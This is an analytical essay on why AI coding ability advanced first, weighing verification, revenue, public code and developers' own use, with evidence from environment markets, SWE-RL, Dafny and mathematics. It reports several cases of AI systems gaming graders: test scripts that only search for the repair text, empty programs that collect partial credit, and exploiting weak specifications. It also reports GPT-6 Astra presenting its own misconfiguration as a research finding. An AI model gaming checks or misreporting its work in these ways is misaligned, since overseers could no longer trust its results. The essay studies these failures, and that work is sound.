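These are small sums for the leading companies. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks. Barber and Denain compare that $1 billion with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2026.

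Companies also have to keep spending on new tasks, because a model learns little from a task it nearly always passes. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. A copied website can stay useful for years, but it needs new tasks as models improve. If companies buy one batch of tasks in a field and then lose interest, models should improve in that field for a while and then slow down.

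In the interviews, one founder expected rapid growth in tasks based on routine office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, because AI companies favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable." On this account, a skill must be both valuable and quantifiable to attract much training, and customers' willingness to pay determines which of the checkable skills come first.

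Mathematics offers some support for the demand explanation. Maths and coding tasks came first, and programs can grade both. Coding remains a major source of demand, but one interviewee thought that maths "might be shrinking." Ease of checking can't explain that difference. Demand from customers might, but so might the reason one founder gave, which is that buyers believe practice in maths does less for a model's other skills.

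Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe a similar market. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the AI and chip industries, and much of what they report about particular companies is their own inference. Coding environments were the most sought after in January 2026. Demand was so strong that, they believe, buyers were acquiring failed startups just to turn the startups' private code into practice tasks. Anthropic was often a new environment company's first customer. It bought mostly coding environments but was increasing its purchases for computer use and biology. Google's research teams bought their own environments, mainly for coding and computer use.

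There is some evidence that these purchases determine what a model is good at. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. The improvements over those 18 months therefore came from later stages of training, where the company chooses the tasks. Kourabi and Patel also attribute advertised improvements in making slides and spreadsheets directly to extra reinforcement learning. The commercial explanation predicts this, since few developers would train a model to make slides unless customers would pay for that ability.

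### Why the same money buys more in code

Demand produces more progress in some fields than in others. SWE-rebench, a public pipeline, shows how cheaply developers can produce coding tasks. It starts with about 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to 30,000 public software projects and uses a language model to work out how to install each project. It then keeps a change only if tests like those in SWE-bench Verified confirm that the programmer's solution works. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about one in 21. Commissioning that many tasks from people at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $4 million and $43 million.

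Office software has no comparable supply, so companies have to build copies of it and pay people to invent the tasks. One researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that "everyone" uses AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. The founder of one environment company said that finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and checking the quality of their work was. Buyers would still face that problem even if they had unlimited money.

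The contrast is greater in biology. Kourabi and Patel note that one experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours or days, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times and have every attempt graded for very little money. Money spent to meet demand therefore buys much less practice in biology than in coding.

Companies plainly wanted AI that was good at computer use. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users, and Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic had made computer use a high priority for some time. Yet in METR's 2025 comparison, computer use was about two years behind software. This suggests that demand and spending on training don't always produce a skill quickly, but it doesn't refute the commercial explanation, because some of the spending may have come too late to affect METR's results.

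### Developers as customers, testers and judges

An engineer at an AI company who asks a model to change training code is using the company's own product. If the patch passes every test but duplicates an existing function, the engineer sees the fault at once, knows why it matters and may be able to turn it into a practice task for the model the same afternoon. A payroll clerk who notices a wrong deduction can complain to the software supplier, but the complaint may never reach anyone who trains models.

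This could explain how models improve at things that tests don't measure, such as the code quality that METR saw rise with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Engineers who read the models' code every day may have supplied the judgement that tests couldn't. Anthropic does examine habits that a test suite would miss. Willison (2026) describes an experiment testing whether Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently depending on who owns the code. When the prompt presented the code as someone else's or didn't mention ownership, the model tended to build on the program's existing structure, even if that meant some duplication. Only people who care about working with other programmers' code would think to test for that.

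Anthropic's engineers now depend heavily on Claude. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic article summarized by SmarterX, says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own software. Ducellier (2026) reports in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* that by October the S-1 put the share of Claude's own code that Claude writes at 90%. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, says in *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) that with Claude, engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter and coding is "no longer the bottleneck."

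The volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, and a model that writes wordy code will raise the total. These figures also come after most of the progress they might explain, because engineers could hand over 80% of their coding only once models were good enough to do it. Their heavy use of models is better evidence of a current feedback loop than of what first put coding ahead.

Tool makers can also learn from outside users. Cursor and Windsurf make code editors with built-in AI. Such editors can record whether a programmer keeps, changes or rejects a suggested edit, and each decision is a free, rough grade. Kourabi and Patel say that carefully selected user data lets both companies train competitive models without the resources of a leading AI company. Barber and Denain also mention Cursor as a company that can turn user data into training tasks.

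These grades can reward the wrong things. Programmers accept code they haven't read closely, and the maintainers in *Merged, Not Measured* accepted changes that were supposed to make code faster but didn't. But the grades cover some of what tests leave out, including whether a person wanted the change. They also make demand and checking harder to separate, because each new customer produces more grades.

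Other products could supply similar verdicts. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Slides, and its staff can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel expected Google to train its models on that behaviour eventually but thought company politics was a bigger obstacle than technology. If they are right, a company needs both users and people inside it who want the skill enough to collect the feedback and train on it. The engineers who build coding models have that motive because they want better ones for themselves.

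### Research as the goal

AI developers also have reason to favour code because better coding models might help them build better models of every kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop," or having AI take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

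This motive influences which tasks companies build. Barber and Denain list expertise in AI research among the reasons companies make some environments themselves instead of buying them. Another is secrecy, since a supplier learns from an order what the company is working on. Google's researchers have looked for environments based on machine learning. One public collection includes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a skill that hardly anyone outside the industry would pay for.

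Judging by the results on OpenAI's own research tasks and METR's test-design task, models are still much worse at AI research than at tidy programming tasks, even though developers want this research done, can judge it themselves and have almost unlimited money for it. This suggests that developers' wishes aren't decisive. The clearest remaining difference between the two kinds of work is that the value of a research idea takes longer to check.

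Developers' own use still has an advantage over revenue as an explanation for coding's early start. AI companies employed programmers before they had many customers, and those programmers could spot a bad suggestion from the beginning. Their wish for tools they could use themselves may have mattered most when models were too weak to sell, but figures from 2026 can't confirm that.

### Claude in software and mathematics

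The best test of whether a company's priorities matter would vary only those priorities and hold ease of checking constant. Anthropic's record in software and mathematics comes close to this test, because programs can grade both subjects and every leading company can train on both. If ease of checking alone determined what models are good at, there would be little reason for one company's models to lean consistently towards software.

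Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that in most generations, Claude models have scored higher on software benchmarks than their overall ability would suggest. They have scored lower than expected on mathematics, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general level.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the method. Its general index assigns every model a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and predicts the model's score as

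$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. To get a software or mathematics score, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and finds the capability $C_m$ that best fits the model's results on benchmarks in that field alone. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model rated 160 overall, but is weaker elsewhere.

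According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the general index since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress. Epoch AI also notes that when the index was introduced, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a one-point gap means a horizon about 15% longer. Gaps this small are well within the margin of error. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o1, for example, spans nearly three points even on the general index, and a score for one subject can be based on as few as two benchmarks. The pattern has repeated across generations, which is better evidence than the gap for any one model.

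The two halves of the finding are also not fully independent, because software and mathematics benchmarks both count toward the general index. A model that is unusually good at software gets a higher general score, which can make its mathematics look weak by comparison even if its mathematics score matches a rival's.

Claude's mathematics then improved quickly. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored under 10% early in the year. Fable 5 made a large advance in software at the same time. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives it 65.5% on a benchmark of software engineering, compared with 45.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.8%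 for GPT-5.5. (Mercor sells training data to AI companies.)

A weakness that disappears within months looks more like neglect than a limit on what Claude could learn. Anthropic may have put more effort into mathematics, or Fable 5 may be better at everything. The source of OpenAI's strength in mathematics is clearer. Kourabi and Patel say that its model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad benefited from large amounts of mathematics and coding data.

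Customers' money is one possible reason for such differences. Anthropic may also have hired more people who are good at training coding models, or obtained better code to train on. Its engineers may have cared more about Claude's help with their own work than about mathematics contests. Any of these would produce the same scores, and some would reflect earlier decisions about what to sell. The comparison is good evidence that something besides checking affects what models learn, but it doesn't show what that is.

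It also does little to explain why coding is ahead of other work. Epoch AI scales the scores for each subject to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the scores can't show whether software has improved faster than mathematics, let alone law. And all the leading companies care a great deal about code. In Lee's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in software by three points, or about two and a half months at the usual pace. Differences in priorities among these companies are too small to explain a lag like the two years in computer use, though having no interest in code at all could have a much larger effect.

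## The case for abundant public code

Models were improving at programming years before RLVR became a major stage of training and before coding tools earned much money. By then, programmers had been publishing their code for decades. Public code is therefore a more plausible cause of the early progress in coding than revenue or RLVR. It explains less of the faster progress since 2024, because AI developers could already collect most of that code by then.

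The amount of public code can't by itself explain why AI coding advanced first, because there is far more ordinary text than code. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) identifies The Stack v2 as the largest public collection of code for training models at the time. The version prepared for training holds about 900 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. FineWeb, Hugging Face's 2024 collection of English web pages, holds about 15 trillion, or nearly 17 times as many. That text probably helps explain why models could write fluently so early, but it didn't make them good at most professional work as quickly as they became good at software.

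### What a code archive records

Public code shows more of the work behind it than most published text does. A novel or a contract usually reaches the public without its drafts or the reasons for each change. A software project on GitHub, the main site for public code, keeps a dated record of every change. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which often links to a bug report. Other people can comment on the request before a maintainer accepts it, and the author may revise the change several times and add tests to show that it works.

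Yuxiang Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected this material for *SWE-RL*. (Yuxiang Wei is not the Jason Wei of verifier's law.) They copied 4.6 million repositories, with each project's code and history, and matched them with GitHub's activity log from January 2015 to August 2024. This produced 24 million accepted pull requests, each with the original code, the discussion, the intermediate versions and the final result. Removing automatic updates, empty changes and other noise left about 11 million.

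Wikipedia is probably the closest equivalent to public code in prose, since it keeps every edit and many of the arguments behind them, but its editors can't run an article to check whether an edit improved it, as programmers can with code.

### From an old repair to a practice task

These records can also supply practice tasks for RLVR. Suppose that in 2023 a programmer fixed the calendar program that crashed on leap-day birthdays, and added a test for the bug. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe a way to turn such repairs into training environments automatically:

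1. Find a pull request that links to a bug report, and skip it if it overlaps with a benchmark. The bug report becomes the description of the task.
2. Have a language model separate the repair from the new tests. If there are no tests, discard the pull request.
3. Restore the broken version of the program but keep the new tests.
4. Have a coding agent install whatever the project needs and write a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a failure.
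5. Run the script on both versions of the program. Keep the task only if the broken version fails and the repaired one passes. Otherwise, the agent revises the script and tries again.

A model in training then receives the broken program and the bug report, and the script grades its repair. Developers can test the script on the broken program, which is known to be wrong, and on the programmer's original repair, which is known to be right. Few other fields have millions of such pairs. Letting the agent revise its script after a failed check raised its success rate from 82.6% to 94% on a set of test cases.

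The agents that write these scripts sometimes cheat by having the script search the code for the text of the repair, which tells the two versions apart without running the program. Such a script would fail any model that fixed the bug with different code. On 320 test cases, Claude Opus 4.5's scripts distinguished the versions 85% of the time, but only 78% of the time without cheating. Chen and colleagues therefore use a language model to inspect each script and reject those that only search for text.

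The model in training can also cheat by looking up the original repair in the project's history. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting that history and any other traces of the solution before training begins.

Chen and colleagues filtered 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 down to about one million, and the agent turned most of those into working tasks. The final collection has 807,693 tasks, about 38 times as many as SWE-rebench, drawn from more than 52,000 projects. At the $200 to $2,000 that AI companies usually pay for a task, commissioning that many would cost between $160 million and $1.6 billion. Public code is therefore a large subsidy to anyone training a coding model.

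The number of tasks also depends on how easily a project runs. C++ makes up 5.4% of The Stack v2, and Python makes up 3.6%. But all nine models that Chen and colleagues tested were worse at building tasks from C and C++ projects than from Python ones. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with 53% of the C and C++ projects and 95% of the Python ones.

Many of the finished tasks still have faults, such as vague descriptions or tests that don't match them. Chen and colleagues built an automatic judge of task quality, but it was right only 79% of the time on human-labelled examples. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using one judge to find tests that require something missing from the description, and another to find tests too weak to enforce the stated requirements.

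Newer methods can use projects that have no suitable repairs or tests. In *ProgramGym* (2026), agents take popular GitHub projects, get each program running and write tests based on what it does. A model then has to reproduce the program. The original program's behavior defines the correct answer, so nobody needs to have written tests in advance. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a Berkeley thesis, reports a similar success with translation. A model rewrote a large C library in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and the researchers checked the result against millions of inputs. Old programs can therefore help train models even if there is no record of how they were written.

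### Rewarding resemblance to the real repair

SWE-RL used old repairs to train a model without running any code. This mattered in early 2025, when setting up thousands of projects to run was still a major obstacle. The model read a bug report and the relevant files, then wrote a repair. A repair in the wrong format scored −1. Any other repair scored between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text matched the programmer's.

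The comparison used a standard Python tool. For two pieces of text, the tool calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in matching passages and $T$ is the total number of characters in both texts. Suppose the correct line is "if age <= 18:". A model that writes "if age < 18:" scores 0.96, although its version is wrong for everyone aged exactly 18. A model that writes "if not age > 18:" scores only 0.76, although its version does exactly the same thing as the original. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reward may discourage correct solutions that differ from the programmer's.

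Reinforcement learning still worked fairly well when Wei and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Given the files that needed changing, the original model fixed 5.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and the trained one fixed 34.8%. Much of that gain came from learning the required format, which the original model got right only 12.2% of the time. A version trained to imitate worked examples built from the same pull requests fixed 29.6%, about five percentage points less than the version trained with reinforcement learning.

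The full system fixed 41.0% of the bugs, which Wei and colleagues believed was a record for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. It wrote 500 candidate repairs for each bug and chose one using tests it had also written. With 20 candidates per bug, it fixed 33.6%.

SWE-RL is good evidence that public code contributes something beyond easy checking, because the archive supplied both the problems and a rough way to grade the answers. In principle, the method could work in any field that has a large public record of problems and the solutions experts accepted. But it depends on partial credit. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because programmers can write the same repair in many ways.

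### Languages with little public code

If public code helped put coding ahead, models should do worse in programming languages that few people use. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested this with languages that programmers invented as jokes or puzzles, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript, but models solved only 0% to 11% of the same problems in the little-used languages.

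A program can check an answer in Brainfuck as easily as one in Python, so ease of checking doesn't explain the difference. But Brainfuck is also hard for people, and AI companies have little reason to train their models to write it. The low scores could reflect a lack of such training as much as a lack of public code.

Coding agents have since done much better. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six agents, which scored from 5% to 98.8% in Brainfuck and from 2.5% to 100% in Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The agents' scores on ordinary coding benchmarks were much closer together. Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program. An agent that knows Python well can write a Python program that generates Brainfuck, so a strong model can use what it learned from other languages to make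 up for a shortage of code in one.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues worked with rare languages that people use for real work. The Stack v2 has about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about two each of Julia and Fortran, which scientists use for numerical work. Earlier studies had found that showing a model the same rare code more often during pretraining helped only slightly, and that further training on it afterward had a negligible effect.

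They used RLVR instead, in Julia, Fortran, Lua, R and OCaml. Their verifier checks only whether a program produces the right output for each input, so problems and tests written for common languages also work for rare ones. Most of the training used 5,369 programming-contest problems. Afterward, a Qwen model with four billion parameters performed about as well in these languages as other open models with 16 to 70 billion.

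Training worked even when the model initially solved as few as 0.09% of the practice problems. It made 32 attempts at each of the 5,369 problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, a model starting at that rate could expect to solve about 150 of them (2.8%) at least once. Each success made later ones more likely.

For Fortran and OCaml, the researchers also showed some of the model's faulty programs to a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, and asked it for 10 to 20 sentences of advice on writing the language correctly. They added this advice to every problem. Setting up each of the two languages took about an hour. Partial credit was less helpful here than in SWE-RL. When the researchers rewarded programs that ran without errors but gave wrong answers, models tended to exploit the reward, for example by writing empty programs.

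### Programs that come with proofs

Dafny is a more demanding test because very little public code is written in it or in similar languages. A Dafny programmer writes a specification that states what a program must do for every possible input. A verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification. Programmers usually have to add annotations to help the verifier, such as a fact that remains true each time a loop repeats.

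In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used the Dafny verifier to train a seven-billion-parameter model. Its average score on new problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, where 1 means the verifier accepted every program. Tan then read some of the programs and found that many had passed without the model solving the problem. One problem asked how to pack cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model's program returned zero. Another problem's specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program just called that function.

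The verifier had worked correctly, but the specifications were poor. Tan used another language model to filter out tasks that were too easy or whose specifications were unfaithful or revealed too much. About half of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection remained. Training on these was much harder. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end.

In Tan's final experiment, the model received the verifier's error messages and had up to four attempts at each problem. It produced a verified program for 31.1% of new problems. Tan compares this with the 9.7% from the previous experiment, but the new model was also more than four times as large and trained differently. A fairer comparison is with the same model before training, which solved 5.4%.

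Better formatting may account for much of even that gain. About 70% of the model's attempts were badly formatted at the start, compared with 1% or 2% at the end. Error messages also rarely helped the model solve a problem, since 87 of its 90 recorded successes on new problems came on the first try.

Five months later, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported much stronger results in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. They gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model a specification and asked it to write both the program and the annotations. On new problems from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, its success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. That includes help from a second model they had trained to write annotations; without it, the rate was 88.7%.

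The main improvement was a reward that gives credit for partial proofs. The verifier reports which requirements it couldn't prove, and the score is a weighted average of the share proved in each category:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of requirements in category $c$ that the program meets, and $w_c$ is the weight of that category. Suppose a task has three requirements for the program's output, in a category with a weight of 1, and one requirement that the program eventually stop, in a category with a weight of 0.25. An attempt that misses only one of the output requirements scores (1 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.25, or 0.73. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, for a total of 3. An attempt that changes the specification gets no bonus and loses a point, so it ranks below any attempt that leaves the specification unchanged.

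When Ma and colleagues rewarded only complete proofs, the model's success rate reached 71.0% instead of 93.5%. When they trained the model to imitate the reference solutions, the rate fell to 53.2%, worse than with no training. They suggest that a model doesn't learn from finished proofs what to do when its own proof is failing.

They also tested the trained model on Verus, a verifier for Rust programs that was not used in this training. Its success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, so the model had learned something more general than how to write Dafny. However, it could already solve some Verus problems before this training, and its pretraining almost certainly included plenty of ordinary Rust.

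Ma and colleagues' safeguards catch a model that alters the specification, but not one that satisfies a specification that was too weak from the start, which is the problem Tan found. Tan's filter rejected about a third of the DafnyBench tasks it examined, so some of the 93.5% may be successes that were easy or proved little. The scores are also slightly inflated because Ma and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same problems they report results on.

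In another experiment, the model had to repair bugs in public Python projects and also prove that a simplified version of the program was correct. The share of repairs that passed the projects' own hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, which is some independent evidence of real improvement. The model had help from a second model, though, and without it the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

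### Removing data on purpose

Most of these studies add practice where public code is scarce. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse of the downloadable version. It launched the model on its own services in October 2026 and promised to let anyone download it by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with the material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

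The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. Finding and exploiting a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot kept its general coding data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that Moonshot had not set out to train a hacking model, and that the ability emerged from broad training that happened to include some security material.

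This is an imperfect test of how much data matters. Maier explains that Moonshot removed security material from both the text the model read and the tasks it practised in reinforcement learning, so either change could account for the drop. Kimi's announcement also describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training after pretraining, so the model probably retained whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks during pretraining. Removing the material before K3's pretraining might have had a larger effect.

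### How much data a verifier can replace

A good verifier can replace most of the worked examples in a particular language. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues improved a model's Fortran without collecting more Fortran code, and Ma and colleagues got far better results from practice than from showing the model correct proofs. Large archives of solutions may therefore matter less now than they did when models learned mainly by imitation.

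Good practice problems are harder to replace. Tan had only 919 filtered tasks for training, while Chen and colleagues built 807,693 from public repositories. A perfect verifier helped little when the specifications were poor. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues avoided this shortage by borrowing contest problems from common programming languages, which works only if somebody has already written the problems and their tests.

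A verifier also can't supply the first successes. The lowest starting success rate reported in these experiments, 0.09%, suggests that a model may need to succeed only about once in a thousand attempts for this training to work. More attempts or credit for partial success can make up for a weaker start. On one set of proof-writing tasks, Ma and colleagues' model went from 3.1% to 68.8% with the help of partial credit. But a model that solves 0.09% of contest problems in Fortran already has considerable programming ability. It can interpret the problem and often work out a method, and mostly lacks fluency in Fortran. Pretraining on other people's code gave it that ability, and none of these experiments shows that a verifier could have done so alone.

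## Checkable work that earns little, and lucrative work that is hard to check

Software rates highly on all four proposed causes, so we can't tell from its lead which of them mattered most. Fields with a different mix of ratings are more useful for working that out. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and "revenue" means what an AI company could hope to earn by selling the skill itself.

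| Field | Cheap checking | Revenue | Public data | Developers' own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | High | High | High | High |
| Mathematics | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Strategy video games | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Computer use | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Law, finance and consulting | Low to medium | High | Medium | Low |
| AI research | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | High |
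| Prose | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

If ease of checking mattered most, AI should have improved early in the first four fields and late in the other three. If revenue mattered most, AI should be almost as advanced in law as in software, and mathematics should have attracted little effort. If public data mattered most, prose should be among the most advanced fields, and if developers' own use mattered most, AI research should have had an advantage.

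### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level math problems whose answers a program can check. In Epoch AI's results, no model released before December 2024 solved more than 2% of them. OpenAI's o1 solved 9% that month, and GPT-5 solved 25% in August 2025. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the benchmark's hardest tier.

The timing points to RLVR. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini within two days of each other in April 2025. GPT-4.1, which answers without first reasoning at length, solved 6% of the problems. o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, solved 10% in one of Epoch AI's runs and 17% and 19% in two others. Part of the gap comes from o4-mini's extra computation on each answer, but a model needs training to use that computation well.

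In July 2025, an OpenAI model also solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Results on the most famous open problems followed in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November, physicists OpenAI had appointed affirmed its AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports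 that Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude.

Alpöge published the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof has 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to check that the theorem in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. Tan's Dafny programs often failed at this step, because they met specifications that required too little. The risk is smaller for the Riemann proof, since experts need to examine only one statement and the definitions behind it.

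The proof fails as an explanation. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop." Claude succeeded at the task a program could score but failed at the one only a reader could judge. This contrast supports the checking explanation better than a comparison between fields does, because the model, the company and the theorem are the same in both cases. However, nobody knows whether a short explanation of this proof exists, so the failure may not be entirely Claude's fault.

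Mathematics has attracted a lot of AI investment despite having few customers, which suggests that customers' money alone does not decide what AI learns. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Yet Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve Navier–Stokes. Solving a famous problem brings prestige and helps a company show investors and recruits how good its models are. Companies also hoped that practice in mathematics would teach models to reason. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics as well as code.

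The demand explanation can therefore still hold if demand includes anything a company badly wants, whether or not customers pay for it. But we would then need to explain why companies wanted mathematics and not, for example, better philosophy. They did so partly because mathematics was so easy to check. Barber and Denain note that most mathematics problems need only a question and an answer, not a simulated setting. If that made mathematics attractive as a benchmark and as training material, easy checking helped attract the investment.

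A fairer test would be a checkable skill that companies had no reason to want. The video game Slay the Spire comes closer to this than mathematics does, since a program can check whether the player won and hardly anyone would pay an AI to play. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is evidence against the idea that progress requires revenue, but it doesn't clearly show that easy checking caused the improvement, because easy checking helps only if somebody uses it in training. If no company trained its models on the game, they must have improved because of skills they learned elsewhere.

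### Grading professional work

A lawyer who drafts a lease may find out only years later, in a dispute, that a clause doesn't work. A consultant may never find out whether the advice was good. Developers can't write a test suite for such work, so they often use rubric grading, in which an expert writes a list of criteria and usually another model marks the work against it. The criteria for the lease might be that the draft states the notice period and who pays for repairs, and that it follows the law on deposits. The score is the share of criteria that the draft meets, sometimes weighted by importance.

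Each of these questions is easier to answer than whether the lease is good, so rubrics let companies train models on work they couldn't otherwise grade automatically. But a draft could meet all three criteria and still contain contradictory clauses. Partial credit can also make work that nobody would accept look better than it is.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, including graphic design and research planning. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would still have rejected the work or sent it back for changes on every task. The models may have earned many of their points on the easier criteria. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

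While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A careless grader could easily miss this mistake, because a report like that can have a clear finding, supporting numbers and a sensible structure and still be wrong.

The models generally did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. This is what the checking explanation predicts. Newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard in Hong's November tests, but Fable 5.1 was good enough at basic charts that Epoch AI dropped that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it.

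Tests of wider professional work don't agree on which model is best. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 professions. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 24% of them and Claude Fable 5 passed 22%, according to besthub.dev's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*. But Fable 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 on freelance projects at around the same time, which suggests that professional work covers several skills that don't improve together.

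SemiAnalysis built another test, GDPx, around the fields where it thinks the strongest models will be most valuable, including law, finance, trading and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first across the 206 tasks but describe it as bad at software engineering. A model can therefore lead in lucrative work overall without leading in code. This counts against any theory that other professional skills simply follow from coding, though a ranking of models doesn't measure how far AI has come in law compared with software.

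AI research is the opposite of mathematics, because developers want it done more than almost anything else but have trouble judging it quickly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the models had never seen. The models ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. A program can measure whether a new technique works, but each check requires an expensive experiment, so a model can't make thousands of attempts as it can when fixing a bug.

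### Freelance projects

Results on the Remote Labor Index are harder to explain by cheap checking. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best score as 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, the following summer. That November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model.

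That is a rise from six projects to 99 in little more than a year. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the latest score is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the rise. A program can't easily tell whether a client would accept an engagement ring design or an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, so this improvement is evidence against the view that AI improves quickly only where work is easy to check.

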